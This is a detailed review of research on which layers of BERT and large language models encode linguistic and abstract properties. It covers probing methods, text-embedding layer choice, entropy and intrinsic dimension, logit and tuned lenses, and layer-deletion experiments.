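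The measure of context length is also rough. "Toronto" is a single word, so its context length is minimal, but a model needs a word like "smoked" or "playoffs" to recognise it as a team. The measure misses this dependence on more distant words, which may partly explain why entities come after dependencies of the same measured length. Slobodkin and colleagues also trained each probe on examples of all lengths and separated them by length only for testing, which saved computation but may have left the probes with less training on rare lengths.

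### Spread-out tasks and the GridLoc probe

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, questioned the measures by comparing each with the order of the eight tasks in the pipeline. The expected layer correlated very strongly with that order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, which with eight tasks is compatible with no relation). The claim of a pipeline therefore depends heavily on the expected layer.

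A task can have a high expected layer even if its largest gain comes early. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The semantic tasks have higher expected layers because their later gains are larger relative to their early ones. In the four-layer example, if every layer contributed 10 points instead of 20, 10, 5 and 5, the expected layer would rise from 1.9 to 2.5. Niu and colleagues found that the unevenness of the gains correlates with the pipeline almost as strongly as the expected layer does (r = −0.869). They conclude that the data would fit equally well if surface, grammatical and semantic information ran in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

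They also object that layer numbers only give an order, so averaging them is a statistical fallacy. This objection seems weaker, because the correlation with the pipeline was still strong (r = −0.793) when they used only the ranks of the gains. Eight tasks are too few to tell whether that differs from −0.869.

Niu and colleagues then re-examined a second study from 2019, by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Two of its ten tasks, finding the length of a sentence and which words it contains, test surface information. The syntactic tasks include detecting two swapped words and finding the depth of the grammatical tree, and the semantic tasks include finding the tense and detecting a word that does not fit. The surface tasks peaked at layers 3 and 4. The syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6 to 9,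 but so did four of the five semantic tasks. Some of the peaks were also very flat, with layers 6 and 11 differing by only 0.3 percentage points for tense.

Niu and colleagues' own probe, GridLoc, is designed to locate a task's information across tokens as well as layers. At each layer, a small recurrent network processes the activations of the whole sentence and gives every token a weight. GridLoc uses these weights to sum the token activations into one vector per layer. A second set of weights combines the layer vectors, and a classifier predicts the answer from the result. GridLoc computes all the weights afresh for each sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues' probes used one set of layer weights for a whole task. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data, giving 600 measurements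 per task.

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree fully and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the ranking of all ten tasks by their most heavily weighted layer and the order surface, syntax, semantics, τ was 0.503. Without the surface tasks, it was only 0.134. The layer weights also varied a great deal between sentences and random seeds. For the swapped-words task, the standard deviation of the most heavily weighted layer across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

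The token weights were more stable. In nearly every sentence, GridLoc concentrated on the same token at every layer. These tokens made linguistic sense for each task, such as the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, and the swapped words for word order. For tree depth, however, the token changed with the layer. On average, prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 and nouns at layer 7.3. An explanation that assigns parts of speech to one layer and syntax to another can't account for this pattern, because nouns and prepositions belong to the same linguistic level.

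GridLoc is good evidence that layer rankings need several random seeds, but it tests Tenney and colleagues' order less directly. It did not cover dependencies, semantic roles or coreference. Three of its five "semantic" tasks concern tense and number, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably grammatical, so their resemblance to the syntactic tasks is not surprising. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights show what a network relies on.

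### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the edge-probing test in Dutch, without controlling for context length. They compared BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, with multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. They probed both 12-layer models for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference, and found roughly the same order that Tenney and colleagues had found for English.

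The layer weights always peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT's large shared vocabulary may force it to start converting its activations back into specific words sooner. In both models the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and declined in the last layers. Two models can therefore share the same order of tasks but handle them at different layers, even if the models have the same depth. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) makes this point about relatives of BERT in its title.

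De Vries and colleagues also compared word classes within one task, part-of-speech tagging. They trained a probe on the embeddings and on each of the 12 layers of both models. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes were right, so the analysis focused on the other 1,720. Small, fixed classes of words, such as determiners, became easier to recognise over the first six layers and mostly stayed that way. Recognition of verbs kept improving for more layers than recognition of nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in later layers.

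BERTje's probes labelled some words correctly in the early layers, incorrectly in some middle layers, and correctly again at the end. For example, they mistook the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-language") for a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. De Vries and colleagues point out that the word has something in common with a name, so the middle layers may represent its meaning at the expense of its part of speech. They recommend combining layers instead of relying on the best one. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) similarly found that the most informative neurons for a linguistic task are spread over all of BERT's layers, but concentrated in fewer layers in other models.

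### Level, length or both

Newer work, mostly on grammar, confirms that distance matters. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large with structural probes, which map activations into a space where words that are close in the grammatical tree lie close together. The test sentences varied distance and nesting separately. For example, the adverbs in "The mouse quickly and silently moves" separate subject and verb without nesting one clause in another. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deeper nesting also lowered it, even when subject and verb were adjacent. But the probes read only layer 16 of each model, so the results do not show whether long dependencies become readable in later layers.

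In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared layers by training structural probes throughout BERT and four other models and scoring 42 grammatical relations separately. In BERT, probes on deeper layers were better at recovering relations between distant words. The average distance between the words in a relation, the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the words that head the relation together explained about 74% of the variation in accuracy between relations. Relations with more diverse heads were harder to recover, so even within grammar, distance is not the only influence.

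Attention can reach any word in one step, so distance alone should not require more layers. Long dependencies may appear in later layers because they depend on intermediate results. In "the keys to the cabinet are big", a network that has already grouped "to the cabinet" can more easily link "keys" to "are". Vigneaux and colleagues cite evidence from Someya and others (2025) that BERT builds grammatical trees from the bottom up. If this explanation is right, context length is partly a proxy for the amount of computation a feature needs.

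There is solid evidence that BERT encodes surface properties early, and good evidence that it does the same for parts of speech, most of which can be read from the embeddings. The evidence for the order of grammar and meaning is much weaker, and that order changes with the measure, the choice of tasks and the length of the examples. But linguistic level probably has some effect of its own. In the two reversals that Slobodkin and colleagues describe, uneven lengths hide the traditional pipeline order. At equal lengths, dependencies come before named entities, and constituents before semantic roles.

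Level and length are also not fully separate causes. Coreference often links distant words because of the kind of relation it is, so comparing tasks at equal lengths removes part of the difference between them. The uncorrected figure shows at which layer coreference becomes readable in ordinary text, while the figure corrected for length shows whether it would still come late if the words were close together.

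No study seems to have repeated Slobodkin and colleagues' comparison across linguistic levels on a recent model. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) still uses BERT to test syntax and semantics, because most research on layers has used it and its tasks are easier to control. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntax comes before semantics in large language models too, but its results only partly confirm this order.

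## Where abstract information is easiest to read in large language models

Unlike BERT, most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. As in BERT, abstract properties are usually hard to read from the first layers, but they rarely keep getting easier to read all the way to the output. For some properties, readability levels off around the middle of the network. For others, it peaks there or somewhat later and then falls.

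### Nine datasets and nine models

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether harder concepts need deeper layers in *Exploring Concept Depth*. They trained a linear probe on every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 18 to 40 layers. Three of their datasets concern facts, four concern emotion (a category that includes sarcasm and hate speech), and two require reasoning. To rank the datasets by difficulty, they gave every example to three chat models and averaged the models' accuracy. The table lists the datasets from easiest to hardest, with the probes' accuracy at five depths of the 28-layer Gemma-7B.

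| Dataset | What the probe has to decide | Chat models | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | is a film review positive? | 94% | 73% | 90% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Cities | is a city in the stated country? | 92% | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| STSA | is a sentence about a film positive? | 91% | 67% | 89% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| HateEval | is a tweet hateful? | 76% | 74% | 80% | 78% | 78% | 82% |
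| Counterfact | is a factual statement true? | 71% | 50% | 70% | 84% | 81% | 73% |
| StrategyQA | is the answer to a multi-step question yes? | 70% | 52% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | is a headline sarcastic? | 66% | 72% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| CommonClaim | is a general claim true? | 65% | 74% | 72% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Coinflip | is a coin still heads up after several people may have flipped it? | 59% | 69% | 61% | 77% | 88% | 57% |

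Sentiment is nearly at its most readable a quarter of the way through the layers, and it stays readable to the end. Accuracy on the two reasoning datasets instead peaks at two thirds of the depth, then drops most of the way back to chance. In the 40-layer LLaMA-2 model, accuracy on both peaks at the halfway point. Jin and colleagues found a bell-shaped curve for the reasoning datasets in all nine models, so their results support "harder concepts need deeper layers" only if "deeper" does not mean the last layers.

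They summarise each curve by its converging point, which they describe as the depth at which accuracy levels off or starts to decline. Their formula is

C = the largest i/d for which |αᵢ/αᵢ₋₁ − 1| < 0.03

where αᵢ is the accuracy at layer i and d is the number of layers. Taken literally, this does not match the description. If a curve rises and then stays flat, the largest i that meets the condition is the last layer, not the layer where the curve flattened. The accuracies themselves are therefore a safer guide than the converging points. According to the paper, Cities rises sharply in the lower layers and then stabilises, the emotion datasets converge in the intermediate layers, and larger models generally converge earlier, relative to their depth, than smaller ones from the same family. Putting a meaningless string in front of the input delayed convergence in Gemma-2B, as did storing the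 weights in 8 bits.

Jin and colleagues do not separate difficulty from abstraction. They present the order of facts, emotion and reasoning as one of increasing abstraction, but they measure how often chat models answer correctly. They also count a dataset as easy if probes succeed at early or middle layers, so the link between ease and early layers is partly circular. The two criteria give different results for Sarcasm, which is among the hardest datasets for the chat models but which a probe reads with 89% accuracy a quarter of the way through the layers. Difficulty also varies a good deal within one kind of concept. Cities and Counterfact both test whether a factual statement is true, but Counterfact becomes readable at a later layer and never reaches the same accuracy.

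Accuracy can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other, as in CommonClaim. Probe accuracy on this dataset hardly changes with depth in Gemma-7B, and the paper concludes that models already understand the task in shallow layers. But the first-layer probe is right 74% of the time because it gives nearly every claim the same, common label. Its F1 score, which is low when a classifier misses most positive examples, is only 0.05. The AUROC, which does not depend on how common each label is, rises from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.75 at two thirds of the depth.

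A cleaner test would keep the subject the same and vary only the amount of computation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) comes close to this. For simple facts, probes for whether a statement is true performed almost perfectly in early to middle layers. For statements that required counting over a list of more than two cities, the probes succeeded only in late layers, much as they did for arithmetic. Both kinds of statement were about cities, so the delay probably comes from the counting. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a similar order without training probes for a concept. It used a tuned lens, which translates an intermediate activation into a next-token prediction. On multiple-choice questions, the early layers already favoured the valid answer letters, and the choice between them came later.

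This evidence suggests that the depth at which a feature appears depends more on how much computation it needs, the strict sense of complexity, than on how abstract it is. Whether a review is positive is fairly abstract, but words such as "worst" often reveal it. The state of a coin after a series of flips is concrete, but working it out requires tracking every flip.

### Choosing a layer for text embeddings

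Jin and colleagues trained a probe for one property at a time. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) asked which layer gives the best general-purpose summary of a text. They turned each layer's activations into text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole text, and scored these on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB): 10 on classification, 9 on sentence similarity, 6 on clustering, 4 on ranking search results and 3 on recognising matching pairs. The models included the autoregressive transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, a state-space model that updates a running state as it processes text instead of using attention.

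In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The size of the improvement may be overstated, because picking the highest of several dozen scores favors layers that scored well by chance, and the last layer's single score gets no such advantage. Many of the tasks also compare embeddings by distance rather than with a probe. A property can be linearly readable in a layer even if distances between texts there mostly reflect something else, so a low MTEB score does not always mean low readability.

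Later work on newer models found smaller gains. In Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) gained up to 4 percentage points on a multilingual version of MTEB by choosing the best layer, the best place within the block, or both. The best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for the other two families. The paper recommends always reading at 60% depth, which avoids picking a layer for each task that scored best by luck. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of models that consult documents before they answer, found that most of its 16 models, regardless of size, were also easiest to read in the middle or upper-middle layers. Two exceptions, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and a 90-million-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba layers, peaked unusually early.

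*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different curve on MTEB, with scores that improved from the early to the middle layers, declined, and then recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not consistently the last one. These results support Skean and colleagues' view that the final layer is a poor default, but contradict the idea that the middle is always the best alternative.

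### Entropy: an explanation or a companion?

Skean and colleagues looked for a property of the activations that would explain why intermediate layers do well. Their main candidate is matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. If each row of a matrix Z is the vector at one token, the eigenvalues λ of ZZᵀ give the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each of their main directions. In its simplest form, the entropy is

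S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are 1, so each p is ½ and the entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two vectors. If the second vector is instead (0.8, 0.6), its direction is closer to the first, and the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The values of p are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.33. If the two vectors are identical, the second eigenvalue is 0 and so is the entropy. Low entropy therefore means that the tokens' vectors are similar, which Skean and colleagues call compression.

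In Pythia, entropy within a text dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepens during training and is larger in bigger models, at least between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. It occurs mainly where a component's output joins the residual stream, while the outputs themselves are only mildly compressed. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, entropy and the other measures the researchers tried all correlated strongly with task scores across layers. The strongest correlations came from measures of how little an embedding changes when the text contains typing errors, and of how sharply the vectors change direction from one token to the next.

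These correlations do not show that compression makes the middle layers more useful, because any two quantities that change smoothly over the layers of one model are likely to correlate. The explanation also fits poorly with BERT, whose entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba, whose entropy curve is fairly flat, since intermediate layers still outperform the last layer in both models. Middle layers can therefore have an advantage without the dip in entropy seen in Pythia. Skean and colleagues did not change a layer's entropy to test whether task scores would also change, and they leave the cause of the compression to future research.

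### A phase of high intrinsic dimension

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measures intrinsic dimension, and its results seem at first to contradict the dip in entropy. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it locally. Points along a tangled thread have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and points on a crumpled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, although both objects lie in three-dimensional space.

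The researchers estimated this number from distances between neighbouring points. In a space of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as rᵈ, so doubling the number of neighbours requires a radius 2^(1/d) times as large. The distance to a point's 64th nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to its 32nd, should therefore be about 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. They used the GRIDE estimator, which finds the value of d that best fits such ratios over all points, and checked that the estimate stayed stable when they doubled or halved the number of neighbours.

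They applied it to OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all of which have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each point was the activation at the last token of a 20-token passage from books, Wikipedia or a mixed collection of texts, with 50,000 passages from each source. Intrinsic dimension was only on the order of tens at every layer but rose to a clear peak. This high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models did not have this phase, and shuffling the words greatly reduced it.

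Three other properties coincide with this phase. First, the activations shift from encoding the surface of the text to encoding its grammar and meaning. Small nonlinear probes become worse at predicting the length of a passage, but reach or approach their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. Second, these are the first layers that work well for other tasks. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments reach their final accuracy here. Third, different models represent the texts in similar ways. Passages that are nearest neighbours in this phase of one model tend to be close neighbours in the same phase of another, though such agreement also occurs in other layers.

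Models in which the phase of high intrinsic dimension started earlier predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the phase's onset and average next-token surprisal. This correlation covers 15 combinations of model and text collection but only five models, so it is weak evidence about models in general. Cheng and colleagues state that a causal link between intrinsic dimension and language processing has yet to be established. The most suggestive evidence for such a link comes from OPT, in which both the phase and the shift from encoding surface features to encoding meaning occur late.

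High intrinsic dimension and low entropy can occur together because they were measured on different sets of points. Skean and colleagues measured entropy across the tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of thousands of texts. The middle layers could make the tokens within a text more alike while distinguishing between texts in more ways. Neither measure alone is enough to identify the best layer for a probe.

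In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy mostly levelled off after the phase instead of falling. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) also found a plateau when probing for the level of thinking a question demands, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The point where a property settles still varies between models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, sentiment and toxicity consolidated only in later layers, while truthfulness was easiest to read in the middle. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the best layer for probing truth in seven sizes of Qwen2.5 was at 64 to 80% of the depth.

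### Fifty-eight properties of words

Most of these studies cover a handful of properties each. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) covers 58, including how often a word occurs, how concrete and how pleasant it is, and how strongly people associate it with touch or smell. Most of the values come from human ratings or experiments with human participants. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these values for thousands of English words at every layer of ten models. Five were encoders, which use the context on both sides of a word, as BERT does, and five were decoders, such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, which use only the context before it.

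The main measure is selectivity, defined here as R² on the real values minus R² after shuffling the values among the words. The last layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained only 0.9% of the best layers, and its selectivity was on average 0.07 lower than the best layer's. In encoders, the last fifth contained 7.4% of the best layers, and its selectivity was on average 0.054 lower. The advantage of earlier layers is therefore consistent but modest, at least for properties of single words.

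Selectivity can exaggerate the advantage, because a probe trained on shuffled values can do worse than always guessing the average, which makes its R² negative. An R² of −0.3 on shuffled values adds 0.3 to the selectivity score, so layers where probes overfit more look better. This hardly matters for decoders, where only 0.5% of the best layers by raw R² are in the last fifth of the network, even fewer than by selectivity. It changes the conclusion for encoders, where the last fifth contains 29.7% of the best layers by raw R², more than the 20% expected from an even spread.

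The order in which the properties became most readable varied less between models than their exact positions did. Word frequency came early, and emotional, sensory and social properties came later. The rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.3, and it exceeded 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. BERT shows a similar order, with surface features before meaning, although many of the properties here are correlated with each other. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the older account of a steady progression and the newer account of a peak in the middle could both be right, since the first comes mainly from encoders and the second from decoders.

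### Training objective and architecture

Encoders and decoders differ in both what they learn to predict and which tokens they can attend to, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Skean and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data type by testing five vision transformers. The four that were not autoregressive became steadily more accurate towards the last layers. The fifth, AIM, which learned to predict the next patch of an image, had a dip in entropy and a peak in accuracy at intermediate layers. They conclude that autoregressive training, rather than language data, produces the mid-layer compression. But a single autoregressive vision model is weak evidence, and BERT, which is not autoregressive, also did better at an intermediate layer.

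Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four of them and found that probe accuracy for sentiment rose with depth and levelled off in the upper layers. In the 28-layer Dream, it rose from 88.5% at layer 0 to 97.6% at layer 13. The topic of a text was most readable later, at layer 23 in Dream and layer 28 of 32 in LLaDA. These late peaks fit the idea that autoregressive training moves the peak towards the middle, but the paper did not probe for topic in an autoregressive model of the same design.

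*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compares 6 base language models with 25 embedding models, which have had extra training to produce good text embeddings. It finds the main directions along which texts differ at each layer, and treats the layers' sets of directions as points along a path. For each pair of consecutive layers, it also counts the nearest neighbours a text has in both layers, as a share of those it has in either. It does not measure probe accuracy.

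| Type of model | Number of models | Relative depth of the sharpest bend in the path | Neighbour retention, last third of layers minus first third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders trained for embedding | 13 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Decoders trained for embedding | 12 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Base language models | 6 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

On these measures, the base models are much closer to the decoders trained for embedding than those decoders are to the encoders. The type of network and its original training together therefore seem to affect the measures more than the extra training does. The figures are compatible with the finding that probes often do best at half to two thirds of the depth, because a sharp bend does not mean that a layer is easy to read. Extra training can still change which layer is best. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, the scores of embedding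 models stayed flat or rose slowly through the middle layers and then rose sharply, as expected after training that rewards a useful final vector.

### One token or an average

The choice of token can change the curve as much as the choice of model. In a decoder, only the last token's vector can contain information about the whole text, and attention takes some layers to move that information there. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compared a single token's vector with the average over tokens when probing Llama-3-8B for concepts such as ambition. At layer 0, where vectors contain no context, single-token probes scored close to chance (50%), while probes on the average scored 87% for ambition. The average remained better at most layers, but its lead shrank with depth.

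An average at layer 0 is little more than a list of the text's words, so an accuracy of 87% means that much of this concept can be detected from vocabulary. The early rise in the single-token curve must then come partly from attention collecting words rather than from layers computing a more abstract property. So for the same concept in the same model, a layer sweep may start high with averaging and near chance with one token.

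Tikhomirova and Wulff found a related effect for single words. They presented each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. Giving the model context raised selectivity by a median of 0.112, more than the average loss from reading the last fifth of the layers. Selectivity peaked later and more sharply for words on their own. With context, the probes kept 80 to 90% of their best selectivity over large parts of the network, so the choice of layer mattered less.

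Using the last token instead of averaging over tokens may affect which layers appear to hold the meaning. Cheng and colleagues used last tokens and found that meaning became readable in layers where intrinsic dimension was high. They cite earlier work by Valeriani and others (2023), who averaged over tokens and found that meaning became readable where intrinsic dimension was low. The two studies also used different classifiers, so averaging may not fully explain the disagreement.

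## What the later layers of a language model do

Near the output, a language model has to turn its information about a text into scores for the possible next tokens. The last layer's activation is used only for this. Attention at layer 20 can copy from earlier tokens only what their vectors contained after layer 19, so whatever the last layer adds to a token's vector can affect later tokens only through the word the model writes. Training therefore doesn't reward the last layer for keeping a general description of the text.

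Keeping a description of the conversation's topic can weaken the model's prediction of the next token. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the activation by its length. Suppose the activation has a component of length 3 that favours "Austin" and another of length 4, at right angles to it, that represents the topic. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so scaling the activation to length 1 leaves the "Austin" component at 0.6. If a late layer cancels the topic component, the "Austin" component rises to 1 and the model predicts "Austin" with more confidence. Late layers can also make the topic harder to read without cancelling it, by adding large contributions that concern only the next token.

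In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They translated the activations at the fragment "ook" into words. In the intermediate layers, the top words included "fruit", "thinking" and "orange". In the final layers, "edly", the fragment that completes "crookedly", replaced them.

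### Turning every layer into a prediction

The oldest tool for such translations is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's own last step to the activation h at an intermediate layer:

p = softmax(W norm(h))

W is the unembedding matrix, and p gives a probability for every token. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer uses the same direction for a given token as the last layer. This approximation is reasonable in late layers but poor in early ones.

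The tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, corrects for the difference with a linear map for each layer:

p = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b so that p comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used the logit lens to measure how certain the intermediate predictions are and how far they differ from the final one. Uncertainty stayed high through the first half of the network, then fell steadily as the predictions approached the final one. The researchers also trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy peaked in the middle layers, so the models represented the word's meaning well before they settled on a next token. Csordás,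 Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar turning point in Llama 3.1 70B. From around the middle layers, the logit lens's five most probable tokens overlapped more and more with the model's final five.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* presents tuned-lens results suggesting that early layers favour common words, and that later layers replace many of these predictions as they take in more context. Part of this pattern could come from the lens itself. When an activation contains little information about the next token, the lens best matches the model's final predictions on average by favouring common words.

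A lens designed to predict the model's final output can also hide intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify a spider. Training rewards a tuned lens for translating any sign of a spider directly into "8", and Gurnee and colleagues found that on such prompts it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step. They developed the Jacobian lens to avoid this. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix J replaces A in the formula, and b is dropped. The lens identifies words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later.

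### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues combined their lens measurements with experiments on the layers and proposed that inference has four stages. They deleted single layers, letting the residual stream pass by unchanged, and swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. They did this in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and extended other parts of the analysis to 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, although deleting or swapping layers at the ends of the network did much more damage.

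In the first stage, detokenisation, the model assembles words and names from their fragments. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over a vast number of tokens. Attention in the early layers also concentrates on nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, an attention head in layer 2 combines the fragments of words such as "refurbishments" at the last fragment.

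In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features such as word meaning. Deleting one layer in this stage did little damage, and swapping two neighbouring layers did even less. If each layer needed the exact output of the one before it, a swap should do at least as much damage as a deletion. Some neighbouring layers can therefore apparently work in either order, although Lad and colleagues say this needs further experiments.

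Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint, where the model starts converting features into candidates for the next token. These layers were also robust to deletion and swapping, so those interventions alone do not distinguish them from the feature-engineering layers. The evidence for a boundary comes from the logit lens and from prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons that strongly raise the scores of particular tokens. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. To test whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on them to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several of them did better than any single neuron and better than the model's own average.

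In the last stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons lower the scores of unlikely tokens. They outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers, where the MLPs' contributions also grow. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some models but left those of GPT-2 largely intact. When the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice, repeating blocks from the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain, as one would expect if those layers sharpen them. The conference version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025), renames this stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole framework as a hypothesis.

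The stages describe averages. Their boundaries are approximate, two stages can overlap within a layer, and individual tokens may not follow the common path. Robustness to deletion is also averaged over tokens. If a layer were essential for only one token in twenty, deleting it would still leave 95% of the predictions unchanged. Which layers matter also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that removing shallow layers does the most damage, but that reasoning tasks depend on depth differently from knowledge or retrieval tasks. Earlier studies that Csordás and colleagues cite found that deleting layers harms performance on mathematics much more than on other tasks.

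### How much the second half adds

Because of this fragility, Csordás and colleagues concentrated on mathematics. They reasoned that if any task requires a model to compute one result from another, mathematics should. In most of their experiments, they ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Qwen 3.

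Csordás and colleagues first compared the length of the vector that each layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio should fall somewhat with depth. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream has a length of about 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64, so the ratio falls from a quarter to an eighth. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the added vectors also changed near the middle. Most first-half layers added vectors that pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests that they were erasing features, while second-half layers mostly strengthened what was already there. The researchers caution that this interpretation may not fully hold if features share dimensions.

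They next skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added:

change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

c is a later layer's normal contribution, and c′ is its contribution when an earlier layer is skipped. The recorded value is the largest change over all tokens and problems, because an average could hide a rare but important dependence. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the contributions of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's prediction about as much. So the late layers seem to work on the same prediction largely independently of one another.

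The contrast was greater when the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. The architecture explains some of this, since the output of layer 70 can reach only ten more layers at later tokens, while the output of layer 10 can reach seventy. But that alone would produce a gradual decline, not the sharp drop the researchers found in the middle.

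To find out whether harder problems use more layers, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score. Like Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, it is a weighted average of layer numbers, but the weights are the layers' effects on later tokens. They tested 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts in succession. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. In a separate test on an arithmetic problem, they replaced the activation of one token at a time with an uninformative average. All the tokens, including those for the later steps of the calculation, remained important until about the middle of the network. If the model built each step on the result of the previous one, the tokens for later steps should have remained important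 in later layers. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

In the last experiment, the researchers tested how a deeper model uses its additional layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded most closely to a layer around 24 in the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model probably spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But even the best matches may not be close, and what the maps fail to predict could contain the computations that only the larger model performs.

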